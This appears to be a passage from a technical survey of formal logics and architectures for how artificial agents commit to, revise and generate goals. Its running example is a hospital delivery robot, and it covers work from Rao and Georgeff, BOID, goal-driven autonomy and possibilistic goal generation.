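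- for **open-minded** commitment, *X* is BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(*optional* ◇φ), so the agent also stops when it no longer has the outcome as a goal.

Take three robots that each intend sample s17 to be at the laboratory today, and give them the same afternoon.

| Time | Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:20 | The lift breaks down, but the long route is open | Continues | Continues | Continues |
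| 16:30 | The doctor cancels the test | Continues | Continues | Gives up the goal and stops |
| 16:45 | The laboratory closes for the day | Continues | Stops | |
| 17:10 | A sensor fault places the robot inside the laboratory | Stops, believing it has succeeded | | |

In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome is one of its goals, and it can have that goal only if it believes the outcome is achievable. An agent that has to keep the intention therefore has to keep the belief as well. The blind robot has to keep its intention, so at 16:45 it cannot accept the news that the laboratory has closed, even though believing the news would normally rule out the goal.

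Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent puts off an intention forever, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The theorem guarantees only the belief, so a false belief caused by the sensor fault at 17:10 would satisfy it. The agent will actually succeed if its beliefs about its success are always true, which Rao and Georgeff acknowledge is a strong assumption. They also note that the proof works whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. A more useful theorem concerns a single-minded agent that performs only the actions it intends and, after each step, keeps its beliefs about where those actions lead. Such an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded.

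If the doctor had not cancelled the test, the open-minded robot would have stopped at 16:45 along with the single-minded one, because under strong realism an agent cannot have a goal that it no longer believes to be an option. The open-minded strategy is therefore the most flexible of the three, but how well it works depends on how the agent adopts and drops goals. A robot that gave up its goals too easily would show no commitment. Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixture, in which an agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would stay on the long route without reconsidering it as long as the route remained passable, but would accept the doctor's cancellation.

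### The patient who expects pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. She should not have to intend the pain, but realism makes that intention hard to avoid, because her belief that filling leads to pain is true in all her goal worlds. She has the tooth filled in all of those worlds, so the pain also occurs in all of them and counts as one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque answer that the pain is not a *persistent* goal. If the patient heard of a painless method, she would immediately drop pain as a goal, without first feeling any or deciding that it was impossible. Rao and Georgeff reply that this works only if she might stop believing that fillings hurt. If she will always believe it, she never drops the goal, so the pain counts as intended.

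In their own logic, she can have an extra goal world in which the dentist fills the tooth and nothing hurts, even though she does not believe this could happen. She then gets the filling in all her goal worlds but feels pain in only some of them. She can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for example by taking a strong painkiller with her. But the solution covers only consequences that she *believes* will follow. An agent in this logic still intends everything that follows logically from what it intends. It also intends every logical truth, so the robot intends that the lift either works or does not.

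Rao and Georgeff's logic allows the patient not to intend the pain, but it does not explain how intending the pain differs from expecting it. Bratman's account of the roles of intentions suggests a test. If the patient intended the pain, she would look for ways to ensure it, refuse an anaesthetic because it conflicted with her plan, and try again if she felt nothing, but she does none of these things.

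Fasli gives another example, in which an agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Under realism, it also intends to kill the children. Under strong or weak realism it need not, but it may still bomb the factory. A side effect stops an agent only if it would defeat one of the agent's goals. The hospital robot, for example, may foresee that the long route will drain its battery without intending to drain it. If it also has the goal of keeping at least 20% charge, and believes that the long route would leave it with less, then it believes that it cannot both take the route and keep that charge, so all three constraints forbid it to have both goals. A designer therefore cannot rely on an agent to avoid a harm merely because the agent foresees it.

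### Two targets and one hit

Bratman's player, who shoots at two targets while knowing that she can hit only one, is harder for these logics to handle. She does not believe that either hit is impossible, so each goal satisfies weak realism by itself. But if she has both goals, both hits happen in all of her goal worlds, so hitting both targets is also a goal, and she believes that this is impossible. Under weak realism, she must therefore give up one of the goals, although shooting at both targets may give her a better chance of winning.

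Bratman's own solution is that the two hits are goals but not intentions. Rao and Georgeff's logic rules this out because it requires goals to be consistent too. The nearest equivalent is to treat the hits as conflicting desires and give the agent the single goal of hitting at least one target, with shooting at each as a means to that goal. This works well enough for a robot that calls two lifts knowing that the controller will send only one. Its goal is for either lift to come, so it presses both buttons.

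McCann objected that the player treats each target as she would one she intended to hit. She aims at it, works out how to hit it and corrects her aim when she misses. The objection is stronger when each alternative needs separate preparation. Suppose the robot asks two porters in different buildings to collect the sample, and has to arrange access and a meeting place for each. It then needs a separate subgoal for each porter's collection, and it believes that it cannot achieve both. One could accept McCann's argument and allow conflicting intentions in such cases, but the exceptions would weaken the filter that lets an agent avoid weighing every option. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests a compromise in which the player has a *partial* intention to hit each target. Partial intentions are parts of a larger plan to hit one target or the other, and they do not have to meet the same standard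 of consistency as full ones.

Another solution is to use branching time. The player can then consistently have both the goal that hitting the left target be an option and the goal that hitting the right target be an option, since the two hits can lie on different branches. However, Rao and Georgeff define their commitment strategies only for outcomes that an agent intends to make inevitable, so these strategies would not make the player keep trying for an outcome that is merely an option.

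### Checking plans again when beliefs change

Rao and Georgeff leave aside how an agent forms intentions in the first place and how it modifies them later. More recent work tries to cover some of this in a form that a program could use. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, rank an agent's possible worlds twice, once by how plausible they are and once by how desirable. The agent believes what is true in all the most plausible worlds and desires what is true in all the most desirable ones. An outcome φ is *admissible* as an intention if

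$$\mathrm{AdmInt}(\varphi) \equiv G(\varphi) \wedge E(\varphi) \wedge \neg B(\varphi)$$

A goal φ is admissible if the agent desires φ, φ is true in at least one possible world, and the agent does not already believe φ. A robot's goal of delivering a sample would stop being admissible if the robot no longer desired it, came to know that it was impossible, or learned that a porter had already made the delivery. The definition also has a conditional version, under which finding a porter might be admissible only if the lift is broken.

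The second condition is easy to meet, because a single possible world is enough, however implausible it is. Most of the filtering happens when the agent connects the outcome to a plan. To intend φ, the agent must have adopted a plan that it believes would bring φ about and whose preconditions it believes hold. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (Souza, Moreira and Vieira, 2019) describes programs in which an agent stores what it knows, its ranked beliefs, its ranked desires and the plans it has adopted. The agent doesn't store the outcomes it intends separately, because they follow from its desires and plans.

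When new information arrives, the agent changes its worlds or their ranking. It can discard every world in which the information is false, rank those worlds below all the others, or stop believing something without believing the opposite. It then keeps the largest set of its plans in which it believes each plan's preconditions and each plan's outcome is still admissible. If the lift's controller reports a fault, the robot drops its plan to take the lift and keeps its plan to recharge. It also drops the lift plan if a visitor's remark only leads it to stop believing that the lift works, because it must believe a plan's preconditions to keep the plan. However, doubt about whether an outcome is possible does not make the outcome inadmissible.

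The agent never has to choose between conflicting plans at this stage, because all the outcomes it desires are true together in its most desirable worlds. The player with two targets therefore ends up with the single combined goal again. If she likes the two hits equally, her most desirable worlds include some with a left hit and some with a right hit, so she desires to hit one target or the other, and neither hit is admissible by itself.

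This kind of revision can only remove plans. After the controller's report, the robot still desires that the sample be at the laboratory, but it no longer has a plan for getting it there. It needs another process to generate a new plan, such as taking the long route or using a porter.

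## Deriving goals from desires, facts and failed expectations

When the lift's controller reports a fault, the robot drops its plan to ride the lift and has no other plan. AI researchers have developed two ways for an agent to work out what to pursue next. In one, the agent reasons from general rules about what it believes and wants, and each rule holds unless something overrides it. In the other, it compares events with its expectations, looks for the cause of any mismatch and forms a goal to deal with that cause.

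### From wishes to goals

Planning programs usually take their goals as given, whereas people often revise theirs while they plan. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010) describes a traveller who drops some of the places he wanted to visit on holiday after finding that the trip would cost too much and involve too much travelling. Thomason designed his logic, first published in 2000, to let a program reason about its goals this way.

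Thomason builds it from *default rules*, which the AI researcher Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A rule $A \hookrightarrow C$ lets an agent that has concluded *A* also conclude *C*, unless *C* contradicts its other conclusions. Thomason uses such rules for first-glance beliefs. For example, he has a reason to believe that his porch light is on, because he last saw it on, and a reason to believe that it is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off. His daughter is reliable, so all things considered he believes that it is off.

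Thomason treats desires in the same way. A first-glance desire, which he calls a *wish*, may be impractical or may conflict with other wishes. The wishes that survive these conflicts are the agent's *wants*, and they serve as its goals. In one of his examples, a traveller would like to take a nap but intends to catch a plane, so he can't take the nap. Thomason gives this example only in words, and his basic logic has rules for beliefs and desires but none for intentions. One way to write it down is to replace the intention with the traveller's belief that he will be travelling:

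$$\top \overset{B}{\hookrightarrow} \textit{Travel} \qquad\qquad \top \overset{D}{\hookrightarrow} \textit{Nap} \qquad\qquad \neg(\textit{Travel} \wedge \textit{Nap})$$

The letters *B* and *D* mark a belief rule and a desire rule, ⊤ means that the rule applies without any special condition, and the last formula means that he cannot do both. If the two rules had equal priority, the logic would allow two sets of conclusions, or *extensions*. In one, he travels and does not nap. In the other, he naps and gives up his belief that he will be travelling, merely because he would like some sleep. To prevent this wishful thinking, Thomason gives beliefs priority. An agent may not apply a desire rule if its belief rules lead to the opposite conclusion, so only the extension in which he travels remains.

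Thomason illustrates the priority rule with a hiker who expects rain, believes that rain will make him wet, and would prefer to stay dry. The only extension is one in which it rains and he gets wet. Suppose he would then like to change into dry clothes, but would have to walk home to do so, adding two hours of walking he doesn't want. Now there are two extensions, and the logic does not choose between them. Thomason thinks it should only set out the options. To choose, the hiker has to weigh the discomfort of wet clothes against that of a long walk.

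Giving beliefs priority does not stop all wishful thinking. Suppose the robot wishes to ride the lift and believes that it can do so only if the lift works. If it has no other beliefs about the lift, nothing contradicts the wish, so it concludes that it will ride the lift and therefore that the lift works. In Thomason's version, someone who wants decaffeinated coffee concludes that some must be available. His remedy is to add planning, so that an agent may keep an outcome only if it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of its plan alone. The robot must then believe that the lift works before it can count on riding it.

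With this remedy, however, a robot that wishes the lift were working could plan to ride it in order to make that true, because if the robot rides the lift, the lift was already working. Thomason finds the same fault in an example with toy blocks. He suspects that the solution is to represent causes explicitly, since riding a lift doesn't make it work.

### New desires from old ones

Thomason acknowledges that default logic cannot infer new desire rules, and that a realistic agent would need too many to enter by hand. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, suggest a way to generate some of them. For example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime and knows that this requires toothpaste. A *metarule*, which produces new rules from existing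 ones, turns a desire to do something into a desire for the resources it requires. He therefore desires toothpaste, but doesn't know where to buy any and has no time to find out. His failure to form a plan produces a further desire to know where a drugstore is. When he later walks past one, he recognises the opportunity and buys toothpaste.

Each new desire is linked to the desire that produced it and disappears if that one does. For example, a robot that needs a porter for a delivery and cannot find one could form a desire to know where the porters are. It would lose that desire if someone cancelled the delivery.

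Default rules are poor at finding compromises, however. Wassel and Thomason describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake as much as they want to keep to the diet. A low-calorie dessert might be a sensible choice, but the rules select only one desire or the other. The low-calorie dessert appears in no extension unless some rule mentions it. Wassel and Thomason leave this as an open problem.

### Five rules and a priority order

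BOID, which Jan Broersen and colleagues introduced in 2001, has rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and resolves conflicts by giving each rule a priority. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, describe the original algorithm before revising it. It can be tried out on the hospital robot. At 16:20 the robot is carrying a sample, its battery is at 40% and the lift has stopped. Recharging would take so long that it cannot both recharge now and deliver by 17:00. It has five rules:

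| Rule | Type | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Belief | The lift has stopped | The robot will not ride the lift |
| B2 | Belief | The robot will deliver by 17:00 without riding the lift | It will take the long route |
| O | Obligation | It is carrying a sample | It will deliver by 17:00 |
| I | Intention | It is carrying a sample | It will ride the lift |
| D | Desire | Its battery is below half | It will recharge now |

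The algorithm starts with the observed facts. It repeatedly looks for rules whose conditions hold and whose conclusions don't contradict anything it has accepted so far, and applies the one with the highest priority. It stops when no rule can add anything new. If beliefs have the highest priority, followed by obligations, intentions and desires, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The conditions of every rule except B2 hold. B1 has the highest priority, so the robot concludes that it will not ride the lift. This rules out I.
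2. O has priority over D, so the robot adopts the goal of delivering by 17:00. It follows that it will not recharge now, which rules out D.
3. The condition of B2 now holds, so the robot concludes that it will take the long route. No rule has anything more to add.

Changing the order changes the goal, although the facts and the rules stay the same:

| Priority order | Result |
|---|---|
| Belief, obligation, intention, desire | Deliver by 17:00, using the long route |
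| Belief, desire, obligation, intention | Recharge now and miss the deadline |
| Intention, belief, obligation, desire | Deliver by 17:00, using the lift that has stopped |

Pandžić and colleagues call an agent *social* if it puts obligations before desires and *selfish* if it does the opposite. In the last row, the robot applies its intention to ride the lift before it considers the belief that rules this out, so it forms a plan that cannot work. Putting beliefs first prevents this, and so partly serves as a realism constraint.

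Unlike CANPLAN2's rules for adopting goals, BOID checks each new goal against those it has already accepted. The designer also does not have to decide in advance what the robot should do for every combination of lift, battery and deadline. But each goal in the results is the conclusion of a rule that someone wrote, and the algorithm only works out which of these goals can be held together.

### Acting for a purpose

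Pandžić and colleagues argue that forward rules like these can capture only reactions. A forward rule starts from something the agent has observed, whereas acting for a purpose starts from an outcome the agent anticipates. In their example, the original BOID can represent an agent's plan for dinner with three intention rules: go to the supermarket; if at the supermarket, buy pasta; and if you have bought pasta, have dinner. A separate rule represents the agent's desire to have dinner. These rules don't record that the agent is going to the supermarket *because* it wants dinner.

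The revised version adds rules that run backwards, such as "in order to have dinner, buy pasta" and "in order to buy pasta, go to the supermarket". The agent starts with the dinner it wants and follows the chain back to an action it can take now. It then stores the result as forward intention rules, which it can carry out in the usual way.

Backward rules can also explain a priority. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID will make the agent help if the designer gives the rule about drowning children a higher priority than the rule about promises, but the rules don't include the designer's reason for that choice. In the revised version, the agent would help to save a life and would meet the friend to keep a promise. The designer gives saving lives priority over keeping promises, and the agent works out from this that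 it should help the child.

The revision also prevents the wishful thinking about coffee. The agent cannot infer from "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available" that there is any. Instead, it forms a conditional intention to have decaf if there is some. If it firmly believes that there is none, it intends not to have any. Similarly, the robot would intend to ride the lift if the lift works, without inferring whether it does.

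The criticism of forward rules is partly right. B2 is a forward rule that leads from an end (delivering on time) to a means (the long route), and Thomason uses a similar one that leads from having decaf to ordering it. But he calls this a crude substitute for planning, and his full logic searches for actions that would bring about the desired outcome. The criticism therefore applies more to the original BOID than to default rules in general. Backward chains also have to start from outcomes that the agent pursues for no further reason, such as saving a life, and the designer has to supply these. Pandžić and colleagues support their proposal with definitions and worked examples, but do not report tests of a running agent.

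### Taking an umbrella if it rains

Boutilier, in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, derives goals from a ranking of outcomes. Like Souza and colleagues, he ranks possible worlds twice, once by how desirable they are and once by how normal. An agent has a *conditional goal* of *B* given *A* if *B* is true in the most desirable worlds in which *A* is true. In his main example, the agent ranks four outcomes from best to worst:

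1. it stays dry and the agent has no umbrella;
2. it rains and the agent has an umbrella;
3. it stays dry and the agent has an umbrella;
4. it rains and the agent has no umbrella.

Boutilier has the agent add what it expects by default to what it knows, and only then look for the most desirable worlds. Suppose the agent knows only that it is cloudy, and clouds normally bring rain. In the best worlds with both clouds and rain, the agent has an umbrella, so its goal is to take the umbrella. It also rains in those worlds, but rain is not one of the agent's goals because the agent cannot control the weather. If the agent ignored its default expectation of rain, it would leave the umbrella at home, because in the best cloudy worlds it does not rain and the agent has no umbrella.

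The agent also has to avoid treating things it can change as fixed. Boutilier imagines a robot that finds his office thermostat set high. In the best worlds in which the thermostat is set high, it is of course set high, so the robot would never turn it down. He therefore defines a goal as a statement α that the agent can control and for which

$$I\big(\alpha \mid UI(KB)\big)$$

holds. *KB* is what the agent knows, *UI(KB)* is the part of its beliefs (including its default conclusions) that it cannot influence, and the formula means that α is true in the best worlds that fit those beliefs. The setting drops out of the calculation at this point, but the robot can first use it as evidence of what Boutilier wants. He normally wants the thermostat low. A high setting suggests that he turned it up himself and wants it high, unless he has stayed at home, in which case the caretaker probably did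 it. The robot knows that he is at home, infers that he wants the thermostat low, and adopts the goal of turning it down.

The system needs no rule linking clouds to umbrellas, because the agent connects them through its rankings of what it expects and what it prefers. If the agent has no idea whether it will rain, these rankings do not determine what it should do, since leaving the umbrella at home could lead to the best outcome or the worst. An *adventurous* agent aims for the best possible outcome and leaves the umbrella at home, while a *cautious* agent compares the worst outcome of each choice and takes the umbrella. The designer therefore has to specify the agent's attitude to risk as well as the two rankings.

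### When the lift does not come

In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent reconsiders its goals when an expectation fails. In the version Aha describes, the planner produces a sequence of actions and the states expected after each one. While the agent carries out the plan, a controller performs four steps. Suppose the robot calls the lift at 16:20 and expects the button to light up and the doors to open within two minutes.

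1. *Discrepancy detection* compares what the agent observes with what it expected. The button stays dark and the doors stay shut.
2. *Explanation generation* looks for a cause. A fault in the lift would explain both observations, but the corridor lights have also gone out. The robot infers a power failure, which explains everything.
3. *Goal formulation* produces a goal from the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state. The robot has a rule that if the power fails while it is carrying blood, it should protect the sample. It forms the goal of putting the sample in a refrigerator with a backup supply, and gives this goal a high priority.
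4. *Goal management* updates the set of pending goals and selects one to pursue. The robot chooses to protect the sample and keeps the delivery as a pending goal for when the power returns.

If the lift alone had failed, the robot could have kept its delivery goal and planned a new route. Its choice of goal therefore depends on its explanation, and a wrong explanation can produce a wrong goal. For example, if a technician has switched off the lift and the corridor lights for maintenance while the rest of the building has power, the robot will leave the sample in a refrigerator and miss the deadline, even though the long route to the laboratory is open.

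In terms of Cox's function β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′, *s* is the state in which the power has failed, *g* is the delivery and *g*′ is the protection of the sample. Cox breaks the change down into a series of transformations, which the agent chooses from a set Δ:

$$\delta_n\big(\ldots\delta_2(\delta_1(g))\ldots\big) = g'$$

Each transformation δ turns one goal into another. It may delete a goal, replace it with a subgoal or leave it unchanged. This gives researchers a common way to describe agents that change their goals, but not a method for choosing a transformation. Goal-driven autonomy does not provide one either, because it does not specify an algorithm for any of its four steps. A designer could implement the third step with a short list of rules or something much more elaborate.

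### Tests under water and in the air

Aha's group tested the approach on a small unmanned underwater vehicle, using an adapted version of their first goal-driven agent, ARTUE. Such vehicles may be out of contact with their operators for weeks. The group gave the vehicle the goals of reaching a starting point, surveying an area and returning to the launch point. They also simulated a surface vessel that crossed the area, making engine noise and, in some trials, sending out sonar pings to search for the vehicle.

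The agent treated engine noise as a discrepancy and explained it as another vessel within range, but formed no new goal. If it also detected pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile and formed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stopped, it returned to its earlier goal. The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials, in which the group randomly varied the vessel's route and whether it was hostile. It also responded correctly in six trials in the Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one.

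These trials show that all four steps can run together on a real vehicle with a single-core processor, but not that the agent can work out a suitable response to something its designers had not thought of. The group had decided in advance that the agent should respond to pings by retreating, and a set of rules produced that goal and its priority. The sea was also calm, and the surface vessel was simulated even when the underwater vehicle was in real water.

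In a second application, simulated air combat, an agent controlled a team of four aircraft against another team of four. It won 165 of 200 trials and lost 5 against a program that former fighter pilots had helped design. Against a version of itself with all of its main components simplified, it won 127 and lost 50. It also did significantly better than versions with only one component simplified, including one whose discrepancy detector detected only incoming missiles. The full agent changed its goals about five times as often as that version. These results suggest that detecting more discrepancies helped, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from new goals, because the agent sometimes responded to a discrepancy by finding a new plan for its existing goal.

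### A robot on an island

Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, imagines a household robot, Alfred, whose goals all become useless at once when it is separated from its family on a sea voyage and ends up on a desert island. Alfred has a full battery and working parts, but there are no floors to vacuum. Addison gives Alfred a motivation system, based on psychological theories of personality and values, that helps it choose its own goals. Alfred's profile includes scores for five personality traits and ten values, along with roles such as "housekeeper" and drives such as keeping order. The system ranks possible goals by how useful they are and how well they fit this profile. It also records how each attempt turned out and uses the record in later choices.

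Addison compared versions with and without the motivation system across 100 runs of up to seven goals each. Each goal had a fixed utility between 0 and 20, and the version with the motivation system achieved higher total utility overall. According to the abstract, which an AI conference reprinted as Addison (2026), *La VIDA*, the results suggest that this version pursues more useful goals.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two versions had different goals to choose from. The version without the motivation system worked in the family home and had three goals: cleaning, maintaining itself and recharging. The other version was on the island and could also cook, farm and explore. It might have scored higher because some of the extra goals were worth more. *La VIDA* (Addison, 2025), the journal version of the paper, adds that the island goals' numerical values were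 generated at random once and then reused, so the result could also depend on that one draw. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and proposes repeating the experiment with many sets of random values. A fair test would also put both versions in the same place with the same six goals.

Addison uses "goal formulation" to mean choosing the next goal from a library. She wrote that library and the plans for each goal by hand, so Alfred does not invent any goals on the island either.

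### What the designer still supplies

In all of these systems the agent works out its current goal while it runs, but it does so from stored material.

| System | What the designer stores | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| Thomason's logic | Belief rules and desire rules, with beliefs given priority | Which desires can survive together, and a plan for them |
| BOID | Rules of four types and their priorities | Which conclusions survive |
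| Boutilier's conditional goals | Rankings of worlds by desirability and normality, a list of what the agent can control, and an attitude to risk | What is best, given what the agent expects |
| Goal-driven autonomy on the underwater vehicle | A model of actions and events, and rules that link situations to goals and priorities | What caused the discrepancy, and which goal to pursue now |
| La VIDA | A library of goals and plans, and a motivational profile | Which goal ranks highest |

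If the robot keeps putting samples in the refrigerator, the operator should first check whether the power has really failed. If it has not, the explanation is wrong. If it has, and the operator still prefers the robot to deliver samples, the rule linking power failures to refrigerators has to change.

Agents can learn these links, so designers do not have to write them by hand. Aha describes one project in which an agent learned a function from states to goals by active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to ask about. In another, agents in a strategy game used reinforcement learning to learn which goal each type of unit should pursue. An agent that learns its links still stores them and applies them to new situations.

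The rules in BOID and on the underwater vehicle either apply or do not. If a visitor's remark is enough to make the robot believe that the lift has stopped, B1 applies just as it would after a fault report from the lift's controller, and the robot takes the long route with equal confidence.

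## How the strength of the evidence sets the strength of a goal

A fault report from the lift's controller ought to change the robot's goals more than a visitor's passing remark. This requires the designer to know which beliefs a goal depends on, and the agent to hold those beliefs to different degrees and reflect the differences in its goals. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri catalogued the beliefs that goals depend on, and the computer scientists Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi worked out how degrees of belief carry over to goals.

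### The beliefs between a desire and an action

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, start from a strong postulate, which is that a cognitive agent cannot form, keep, choose or pursue any goal without relevant beliefs to support it. They then describe four stages between the first stirring of a desire and an action. At each stage the agent must have certain beliefs and must lack others. For the hospital robot, the stages might look like this:

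| Stage | What the robot must believe, or not believe | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | It believes something that sets off the desire, such as that there is a sample on the counter | It never forms the desire |
| Evaluation | It does not believe that the sample is already at the laboratory, that it will get there without the robot's help, or that it cannot get there | It still has the desire but does not consider pursuing it |
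| Deliberation | It does not believe that the delivery would cost too much, or that it conflicts with a goal that is more valuable or more urgent | It pursues the other goal, or neither |
| Checking | It believes that some action would deliver the sample, and does not believe that it lacks the skill or that conditions are wrong | It keeps the goal but does not act yet |

A robot that has no idea whether the laboratory is open therefore passes the evaluation stage, which requires only that it not believe delivery is impossible. But it gets stuck at the last stage if it has no idea how to get there, because that stage requires a positive belief about the route or method.

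Goals can conflict in three ways. Two goals may be impossible to achieve together, or they may compete for the same resource, such as the robot's battery. They may also be two means to the same end, such as taking the lift and handing the sample to a porter, where doing both would be a waste.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define intentions as combinations of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treated them as basic states alongside beliefs and desires. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome for later if it has chosen the outcome as a goal, has chosen to perform some action, and believes the action is a means to the outcome. This becomes an intention for the present once the action has also passed the checking stage. *Intentions in the Light of Goals* adds that an intention need not begin with a desire, since a desire is only one kind of goal. For example, the robot's intention to deliver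 might begin with an instruction from a nurse.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi list several doubts about their own model. The stages may run in parallel or in a different order, because people sometimes plan before they decide. An emotion might activate a goal without any belief. They also ask whether an agent needs beliefs about a goal's value, when a plain preference might be enough. The journal article that followed, *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), presents the analysis informally, as a foundation for formal models, and doesn't provide a way to calculate what happens when the robot half believes that the laboratory is open.

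### A desire as strong as its weakest premise

da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008), in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, give each source of information a degree of trust between 0 and 1. The agent believes what a source tells it to a corresponding degree, and rules turn beliefs into desires. Unlike the default rules in BOID, these rules can apply partially. A rule is only as strong as the weakest of its conditions, and a desire takes the strength of the strongest rule that supports it:

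$$\mathrm{Deg}(r) = \min_{c\,\in\,\text{conditions of } r} \text{strength}(c) \qquad\qquad J(d) = \max_{r\ \text{supports}\ d} \mathrm{Deg}(r)$$

The conditions can include other desires as well as beliefs. There are also unconditional rules, which simply assign a desire a fixed strength.

Suppose the robot has two rules for wanting to deliver a sample. One applies if a sample is waiting and the laboratory is open. The robot believes the first condition to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.7, so this rule supports delivery at the lower value, 0.7. The other rule applies if the patient is seriously ill, which the robot believes to degree 0.4, so it supports delivery at 0.4. The desire to deliver takes the higher of the two rules' values, 0.7.

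A ward clerk, whom the robot trusts to degree 0.8, now reports that the laboratory is closed. If a message has trust α, the robot changes its belief in a statement *b* as follows:

$$B'(b) = \begin{cases} B(b)(1-\alpha) + \alpha & \text{if the message supports } b \\ B(b)(1-\alpha) & \text{if the message contradicts } b \end{cases}$$

The belief that the laboratory is open falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

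| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| A sample is waiting | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The laboratory is open | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Support from the first rule | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Support from the second rule (the patient is seriously ill) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desire to deliver | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The clerk's message doesn't remove the desire, because the second rule doesn't depend on the laboratory being open. A message the agent doesn't trust at all changes nothing. If the visitor had made the same report with trust 0.2, the belief and the desire would both have fallen only to 0.56.

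Taking the minimum and the maximum has some odd effects. Ten separate rules that each support delivery at 0.4 give a desire of 0.4, the same as one rule, so weak reasons never combine into a stronger desire. Repeated messages do accumulate, however. If the visitor repeats his remark ten times and the robot treats each repetition as new information, its belief that the laboratory is open falls from 0.7 to about 0.08. The order of messages also affects the result. If two sources, each trusted at 0.8, contradict each other about the laboratory, the belief that it is open ends at about 0.19 if the message that it is closed comes last, and at about 0.83 if the message that it is open comes last.

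The 2008 paper also lets the agent ignore some of a rule's conditions. The agent counts a condition only if no other condition is more relevant and it believes the condition firmly enough for the decision at hand. A doctor, for instance, should want better evidence before operating than before prescribing an antibiotic. In the main example, a surgeon wants to operate if the patient is in danger of death, is not a child, is not very anaemic and is not allergic to the anaesthetic. The conditions about danger and allergy are the most relevant to her, and she counts only what she is certain of. She can see that the patient is in danger, but the report of an allergy comes from a nurse whom she trusts to degree 0.8. She therefore believes "not allergic" only to degree 0.2, so she ignores that condition and her desire to operate has full strength.

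Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this result on the grounds that the patient will die without the operation. But their definition would give the same answer even if the surgeon were certain of the allergy. Her belief in "not allergic" would then be 0, even further below the threshold, so she would still ignore that condition. Applying the threshold to the trustworthiness of the report, whether or not it indicated an allergy, would avoid this.

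### Belief as necessity

The 2008 version sets the degree of belief in "not *b*" at one minus the degree of belief in *b*. A robot with no information about the laboratory, and hence a belief of 0 that it is open, would be certain that it is closed. The later versions avoid this by using *possibility theory*. The agent gives each possible world ω a degree of possibility π(ω), with at least one world at 1, and believes a statement φ to the degree that the alternatives are *im*possible:

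$$B(\varphi) = N(\varphi) = 1 - \max_{\omega \not\models \varphi} \pi(\omega)$$

Here *N* stands for necessity, and the maximum is over the worlds in which φ is false. The robot believes to degree 0.7 that the laboratory is open if the most possible world in which it is closed has possibility 0.3. If open and closed are both fully possible, the robot believes neither to any degree, which is a sensible way to represent ignorance. The robot can never believe both a statement and its negation to a positive degree.

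That last property makes the agent more sensitive to new messages. *A Syntactic Possibilistic Belief Change Operator* describes a way of revising such beliefs that obeys graded versions of the AGM postulates, the standard requirements for rational belief change. One of these graded postulates requires the agent to believe new information at least as firmly as it trusts the source. After the clerk's message, the robot must therefore believe to at least degree 0.8 that the laboratory is closed, so its belief that the laboratory is open drops to 0 rather than 0.14. The desire to deliver still ends at 0.4 because of the second rule.

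With this operator, however, the visitor's message lowers the desire as much as the clerk's. Once the robot believes to degree 0.2 that the laboratory is closed, its belief that the laboratory is open must also be 0, and the desire again falls to 0.4. The weak message overrides a much stronger belief just because it arrived later.

### Choosing goals from the desires

The 2008 paper uses a planning program to determine how certain the agent can be of achieving a set of desires together. The agent then picks the set it likes best among those that are feasible enough. *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2014) instead judges feasibility from the agent's beliefs. A desire φ is possible to degree 1 − *B*(¬φ), where *B*(¬φ) is how strongly the agent believes that φ is false. The agent finds the most possible desires and adopts the strongest of these as its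 goals.

In their example, a researcher's conference paper has just been accepted. His co-author, who had promised to present it, says he can no longer go, and the researcher believes him to degree 0.75. The researcher therefore wants to pay the registration fee at strength 1, and to travel to Prague and have both a plane ticket and a hotel room at strength 0.75. He has also heard a rumour that the hotels are full, which he believes to degree 0.2. The procedure gives him a single goal, to register. None of his beliefs rules out the trip, but he wants it less than registering, so he does not adopt it as a goal.

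The robot now also has an unconditional desire to recharge, with strength 0.3. Before the clerk's message, delivery is fully possible and has strength 0.7, so it becomes the goal. After the message, the robot believes to degree 0.8 that the laboratory is closed. If it is certain that nobody can deliver to a closed laboratory, delivery is possible only to degree 0.2. Recharging is fully possible, so the robot should adopt it as the goal, even though the desire to recharge is weaker.

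The published algorithm gives a different answer. It starts with the strongest desires and adds weaker ones until the set passes a test of possibility, but the set passes if any desire in it is possible enough. Delivery fails the test by itself, so the algorithm adds recharging. The pair passes, and the robot adopts both goals, even though delivery failed the test. An earlier version produced a single goal of the form "deliver or recharge", for which this test makes sense. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi replaced that goal with the set of separate desires and incorrectly described the change as equivalent. The algorithm would match their definition if it dropped each desire that failed the test.

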